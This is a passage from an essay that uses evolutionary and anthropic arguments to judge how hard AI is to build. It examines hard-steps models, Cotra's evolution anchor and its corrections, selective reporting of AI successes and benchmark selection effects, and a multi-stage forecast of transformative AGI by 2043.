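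If the last prerequisite appeared only with the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees, the short wait is good evidence that the step was easy. A step that typically takes a million years would almost always happen within 6 million years, so the likelihood ratio in favour of such a step over a hard one is about 180. But the ratio is practically the same whether the hard step typically takes 55 billion years or 10^1000 years. Strong enough biological reasons to expect a hard step could still outweigh this evidence.

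*Computation complexity of AGI design*, an online post, describes how a hard step could have happened so late. It divides intelligence into an "easy" module, which natural selection can improve gradually, and a "hard" one, which evolution could produce only by extraordinary luck. In this account, a chimpanzee-like ancestor acquired the hard module, and natural selection then rapidly adapted the easy one to work with it. This would be less plausible if the hard module had needed something that had evolved only shortly before. The author's best candidate is hands, which the post dates to about 100 million years ago. The table gives a 9% chance of a wait that short, so the timing makes the account somewhat less likely but doesn't rule it out. The timing also provides no evidence that such a module exists.

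Shulman's slides extend the limit of one hard step to the whole period since primates appeared, 55 to 85 million years ago. A second hard step in that period is unlikely but not ruled out, with a probability of 5% to 7%. The model of Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, in which disasters can undo steps, further weakens both this limit and Hanson's similar one. Shulman and Bostrom had anticipated this kind of objection and replied that longer periods also offer more chances to complete the steps, which greatly reduces the effect of disasters at plausible rates.

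According to the slides, the small number of hard steps near humanity also means that human-level AI may arrive with little warning after AI reaches the abilities of a mouse or a chimpanzee. This would be most likely if the last stretch of evolution before humans contained no hard step.

### Hard for evolution, hard for engineers

Even if intelligence was very hard to evolve, it might not be hard to build. Shulman gives fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as examples of things that are relatively hard for evolution but relatively easy for modern people. Evolution explores small changes that improve fitness, whereas people can use theory and work towards a distant goal. Shulman therefore treats the difficulty of evolving intelligence as an upper bound on the difficulty of building it.

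Engineers can also choose their target. Natural selection isn't directed at intelligence and often works against it, because larger brains use more energy and animals with them may take longer to mature. Shulman and Bostrom add that much of evolution goes into unrelated problems, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. An engineer can reward intelligence directly, with tests that gradually get harder. Engineers don't have to reinvent the chemistry of cells, since they already have electricity and computers. Their tools may also improve much faster. Moravec (1998) estimated in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* that computers' capacity had been growing about ten million times as fast as that of nervous systems did during our evolution.

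Engineers could also avoid evolution's difficulties by copying what it produced. *Computation complexity of AGI design* argues that general intelligence is too hard to design from scratch and that engineers will have to reverse engineer the brain. A reader replied that evolution may have needed luck to produce the brain, but that brains now develop reliably in every generation from a few tens of thousands of genes. An engineer who understood how they develop wouldn't need the same luck.

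Chalmers has a separate argument for AI, which is that the brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and a close enough simulation would behave intelligently. The selection effect doesn't affect this argument, because we have brains to study however improbable their evolution was. In a second paper called *The Singularity*, Chalmers responded to Shulman and Bostrom. He expressed some sympathy for SIA and agreed that octopuses are evidence that intelligence is easy to evolve, but concluded that the evolutionary argument should have only "a secondary role", behind the one from simulating brains.

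Some things are easier for evolution to produce than for engineers. Flight evolved several times, yet people failed at it until they had sufficiently light and powerful engines. Shulman and Bostrom mention that natural selection acts on organisms in an environment that already exists, whereas engineers may have to build or simulate one. Another reader of the post observed that computers could already beat people at chess but could not yet match a wolf at recognising objects in the wild or controlling limbs. This is the opposite of what one would expect if the human abilities that evolved last were the hardest to engineer.

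We therefore need evidence about engineers to support the premise that what was easy for evolution is not extremely difficult for engineers. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that this evidence has to come from outside the evolutionary argument. They add that someone who thinks engineers could solve even problems that were extremely difficult for evolution doesn't need the evolutionary argument.

### What progress in AI changes

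In 2010 there was much less evidence about how hard it would be for engineers to build AI. Chalmers wrote then that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, and that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him. By late 2026, AI systems have proved famous open conjectures in mathematics, and they often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *Computation complexity of AGI design* had given proving theorems as an example of creative work that AI failed at. Engineers overcame that failure mainly with machine learning, without reverse engineering a brain, which is strong evidence against the claim that they would have to copy one.

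This progress also isn't subject to the selection effect that weakens the evolutionary argument. Humans were bound to find that evolution had produced them, but they could easily have existed in a world where AI research made no progress. Someone who follows SSA can therefore treat success in AI as ordinary evidence that AI is feasible.

The success of language models is weaker evidence that intelligence was easy to evolve than that it can be engineered. These models learn from an enormous amount of text written by people, so they start with products of human intelligence that evolution never had. Engineers could be able to reproduce human intelligence now that it exists, even if it took extraordinary luck to evolve.

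We don't need evidence from evolution that engineers can produce the abilities AI systems already have. Evolution is still informative about the abilities these systems lack, but less so for abilities found only in humans than for those that evolved separately in several lineages.

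## Computing-power estimates and AI milestones already reached

Some forecasters use evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to develop the abilities AI still lacks. They estimate how much computation animal brains performed before humans appeared, and treat this as roughly the most that engineers would need. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step on a computer. FLOPS, with a final S, means floating-point operations per second.

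Shulman and Bostrom start from the roughly 10^19 insects alive today. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, there would be about 10^24 insect neurons, and they multiply this by ten to include other animals. A very detailed simulation of one neuron needs up to about 10^10 FLOPS, and a very crude one perhaps 1 FLOPS. To simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, the computer also has to run a billion times faster than real time.

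Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of neural evolution in one year would take 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS, or about 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP in total. The lower figure looks like a mistake. At 1 FLOPS per neuron, simulating 10^25 neurons at a billion times their natural speed takes 10^34 FLOPS, so the low end should be about 3 × 10^41 FLOP. The fastest supercomputer at the time ran at 10^16 FLOPS. Shulman and Bostrom expected engineers to search far more efficiently than evolution, but couldn't say whether this would reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

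The best-known budget comes from a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. She forecast when developers would be able to afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. To estimate the computation this would take, she compared it with several biological quantities, which she called anchors. One of them, the evolution anchor, is all the computation that animal brains have done since the first neurons. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes her calculation:

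10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP per second each × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

The typical animal here is a nematode, a tiny worm. Today's roughly seven billion human brains, at 10^15 FLOP per second each, do nearly as much computation as all the nematodes, but there were no humans for almost all of the period.

Later accounts differ on the total. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP. That matches a separate estimate by the researcher Ege Erdil, who started from energy instead of neurons. Earth's energy budget is about 4 × 10^24 joules a year. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit, so this budget allows at most about 10^47 erasures a year. Erdil cut that by some eleven orders of magnitude, mainly because real systems are much less efficient and most of the energy plays no part in evolution. This left 10^36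 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years.

*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt's 2023 review of criticisms, replaces the theoretical minimum with the efficiency of an actual brain or body. The resulting estimates are 6 × 10^40 and 2 × 10^40 FLOP, within a factor of about five of Cotra's figure.

Sempere is concerned that rerunning evolution would also require simulating the world the animals live in. The computing power this takes depends heavily on how detailed that world must be. Ahuja and Schmidt calculate that hardware able to run the video game Minecraft would add only about 5 × 10^27 FLOP over the whole period, which is negligible. In the discussion of Sempere's post, one reader worked out that 40% more computing power would provide the equivalent of a high-end graphics card for every ten-metre square of Earth's surface. Giving every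 worm its own card would raise the anchor by about seven orders of magnitude. One blogger estimates that simulating the world atom by atom would take 10^60 FLOP.

### Luck on one planet

Erdil raised a different objection in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*. The anchor estimates how much computation evolution used on Earth, where it succeeded, so engineers should divide that figure by the chance that this much computation is enough on any one planet. A chance of one in a million would raise the estimate from 10^41 to 10^47 FLOP. But our existence sets almost no lower limit on that chance, so the correction could be arbitrarily large.

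John Schulman (an AI researcher, not the Carl Shulman who wrote with Bostrom) replied that picking the best of N independent searches is much less useful than running one search N times longer. So if Earth was the luckiest of N planets, that luck helped much less than N times as much computation would have.

Erdil then used the hard-steps model to estimate how much less. If intelligence requires n hard steps, the chance of completing them grows as the nth power of the time available. A search with a small chance q of success therefore has to run about (1/q)^(1/n) times as long to have a good chance.

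To estimate q, Erdil used Hanson's model of civilisations that expand visibly through space, which suggests that such civilisations arise about a billion light years apart. A cube with sides of that length contains around 10^20 planets, so q is about 10^−20.

| Hard steps | How many times longer the search must run | Corrected anchor (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^20 | 10^61 |
| 2 | 10^10 | 10^51 |
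| 3 | 5 million | 5 × 10^47 |
| 6 | 2,000 | 2 × 10^44 |
| 10 | 100 | 10^43 |

Erdil assumed about ten steps, which gives a correction factor of only 100. Ahuja and Schmidt estimate a correction of up to six orders of magnitude, which gives a range of 10^41 to 10^47 FLOP. A correction of six orders of magnitude is close to the result for three hard steps, the low end of the range they attribute to Hanson.

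Schulman's reply doesn't help if there was only one hard step. A step with a constant rate is as likely to happen on one of a million planets as on a single planet given a million times as long. One long search has an advantage over many shorter ones only when several steps have to happen in order.

The formula also assumes that the steps are about equally hard. Suppose there are two, and one typically takes ten habitable windows while the other accounts for all the remaining improbability. The search would then have to run more than 10^18 times as long, rather than 10^10 times. The timing of the steps on Earth would look the same in both cases, so we can't use the fossil record to choose between the corrections. And if evolution had only one chance to pass some step, running the same search for longer wouldn't help, and engineers would have to start again from an earlier point.

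Other considerations make the correction smaller. The anchor starts with the first neurons, so it doesn't need to account for any earlier luck, such as in the origin of life. Erdil also suggested that the abilities that matter for general intelligence evolved within the last 10 million years. If hard steps come about 300 million years apart, that is too short a time for a hard step, and no correction is needed. However, the wait for a final hard step could have begun long before our ancestors separated from other apes, which weakens this argument. A correction of six orders of magnitude is therefore reasonable if the difficulty was divided among several similar steps, but evolution could have been much luckier than that.

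### Why the forecast was too late

Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of 10%. In an interview for AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she said her overall estimate of the computation required spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. She compared it with the growth of effective computing power, which depends on both how much computation is available and how efficiently developers use it. Her central forecast for transformative AI was the early 2050s.

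By 2026 that looked about twenty years too late, according to Astral Codex Ten, mainly because Cotra had underestimated progress in algorithms. She had expected them to become about 30% more efficient each year, but their efficiency tripled annually. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 program, halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't optimise directly for a task that nobody has yet achieved. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks, where more room for improvement remains. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on her estimate of algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model.

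Effective computing power grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she expected. Growing by twelve orders of magnitude, roughly the distance that mattered for the forecast, takes 22 years at a steady 3.6-fold a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold.

The evolution anchor contributed little to this error. The forecast was a median, and most of this anchor's probability already lay beyond that median. Raising the anchor by six orders of magnitude moves that probability further out but leaves about the same amount on each side of the median. Astral Codex Ten adds that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancelled out. Keeping only the most plausible anchor, based on a human brain doing tasks that take hours or days, would barely have changed the result.

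The correction matters more to people who use the anchor as an upper limit, as Sempere had. They might doubt every other estimate of the requirements but accept that AI would very probably arrive once developers could afford as much computation as evolution used. That argument fails if evolution was very lucky.

Developers have used far less computation than the evolution anchor. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. Astral Codex Ten reports that the computation used in the largest training runs grew about 3.6-fold a year, not counting better algorithms. Six years of such growth from GPT-3's level would reach roughly 2 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly fifteen orders of magnitude below the anchor. Engineers evidently didn't need to match evolution's computation to produce the abilities AI systems already have, though they did have human writing to train on.

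### Hearing only about the successes

People would still have existed to see AI fail, so its successes are ordinary evidence unless they are reported selectively. If a laboratory tries a system on many problems and announces only those it solves, its audience is like the chemist who heard only about a successful run. They can't tell how likely any one attempt was to succeed without knowing N, the number of attempts.

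For AI, N depends on both how many problems people try and how many times they run the system on each. A system that solves a given problem in one run out of a hundred has a better than 99% chance of solving it at least once in 500 runs. If the result is a proof that a computer can check, the failed runs don't make it any less true, but they matter to someone estimating how much computing the next proof will take, or deciding whether to trust the system with a job where nobody can check the answer.

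The number of AI runs, N, has a practical limit because someone has to pay for them, and laboratories can count their runs. If all laboratories together can afford a million runs at a problem, and each run has a one-in-a-trillion chance of success, the chance that any succeeds is one in a million. An announced success is therefore strong evidence against chances per run far below 1/N, even if nobody reports the failures. A similar limit was of little use for life on Earth because N, the number of planets, might be 10^100.

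Proofs of the most famous conjectures are stronger evidence of what AI can do than the same number of solutions picked from a long list of minor problems. There are few such conjectures, and mathematicians singled them out long before AI systems could attempt them. Suppose laboratories work through a list of seven famous problems and report that they have solved at least one. The probability of this is 52% if the chance per problem is one in ten, and 0.7% if it is one in a thousand, a likelihood ratio of about 75. If they instead try 1,000 obscure problems and report at least one solution, the ratio is only 1.6.

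If the laboratories also published their failures, the long list would be more informative, because 1,000 results give a much better estimate of the chance of success on each problem than seven do.

### Counting the failures too

Some reports from 2026 give success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. These rates are much more informative than a list of impressive tasks that the agents completed, because they also account for failures.

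The agents' success rates still depend on which tasks researchers gave them. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the increase may come from changes in what researchers delegate. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task, and monitoring went from a tenth of the tasks to half, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 52% without the agents getting any better. Researchers who come to trust the agents may also give them harder work, which would hide some of the improvement.

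Agents finished longer tasks more often than multiplying their success rate on shorter ones would predict. If a task twice as long were two shorter ones in a row, each with an independent 46% chance of success, agents would finish about 21% of the longer tasks, but they finished 35%. In March, the same calculation would have given 5%, compared with an actual 13%. Success in one part of a task may make success in the next more likely, or researchers may delegate long tasks only when they look straightforward.

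Testing a system once on each question can also hide how reliable it is. A model with an independent 97% chance of answering correctly on every try would score about the same as a model that always failed on the same 3% of questions and got the rest right. But the first model would answer a given question correctly five times in a row about 86% of the time. If only the best of five tries counted, it would score almost 100% while the second model stayed at 97%, even though users would find the first model's answers harder to predict.

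Selection can make AI look worse as well as better. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) tests AI agents on tasks they carry out through a body, mostly in simulation. Its core set leaves out tasks that its designers judged easy or that the model GPT-6 Luna solved in a trial run. Success rates are therefore lower on the core set than on the full exam. This is a sensible way to find out what AI can't yet do, but treating the core set as a random sample of such tasks would lead someone to overestimate their difficulty.

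The exam's failures are also hard to interpret individually. Each agent gets one attempt per test, so the results can't separate its ability from luck. Some groups have only five or six tests, and an agent that fails all six could still have a success rate as high as 39%, by the same 95% standard used for the upper limit on the chance of citrate use in Lenski's bacteria. Of the exam's 1,156 tasks, 392 have no reference solution, so some of them may be impossible in certain settings, and failing an impossible task isn't evidence about the agent's ability.

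### Ten stages to 2043

AI forecasters have also multiplied the chances of successive stages, with results that resemble a pessimistic Drake-style estimate. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, their entry in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Each chance assumes success in the earlier stages. They defined transformative AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at or below human cost, which they set at $25 an hour, and they required it to be in large-scale use by 2043.

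| Stage | Chance |
|---|---|
| Developers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Industry produces cheap, good robots in quantity | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% |
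| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give low odds. Getting above even 10% would require the probabilities to average about 79%. They considered the two obvious faults, leaving out alternative paths and failing to make each probability conditional on earlier success, and concluded that they had avoided both. For example, they had raised the chances of war and regulation because a world close to transformative AGI would be more alarming.

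The forecast can be criticized even if its structure is sound. The 16% for running costs depends on how much computing power a human-level system would need. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based this on the human brain, which they estimated at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOPS. Cotra used 10^15, between 100,000 and a million times less. They gave an 80% chance that the requirement would be within four orders of magnitude of their estimate for the brain, a range that excludes Cotra's figure. If she was closer to the truth, running costs should be much less of an obstacle. Expanding the production of chips and power would also be easier, because it depends on the same computing requirement.

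The final probability also depends on confidence in the framework. Someone who is 90% sure of the 0.4% estimate, but would otherwise say 30%, should end up at about 3.4%. The contest's judges started with probabilities between about 10% and 45%.

Since 2023, AI has advanced fastest on the stages that concern software. Costs have also fallen close to the threshold, at least for research work. In October 2026, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. Infobae reports that each researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent time per calendar day. If these figures describe roughly the same people, and a working day is eight hours, an hour of agent time cost about $50. An agent's hour isn't equivalent to a person's, since agents fail at many tasks but can work much faster on others. Still, $50 is already only about twice the $25 an hour that Allyn-Feuer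 and Sanders gave a 16% chance of reaching by 2043.

Their forecast could still be right, because 2043 is 17 years away and their definition is strict. They expected stunning progress that would fall short of it, and said that even language models as good as people at reading and writing would not be enough. But the progress does raise the product, from 0.4% to 1.7% if the two software stages are treated as certain, and to about 10% if the cost stage is too. The outcome then depends on robots, factories, power stations and politics, and the seven chances given for those may also have been too low.
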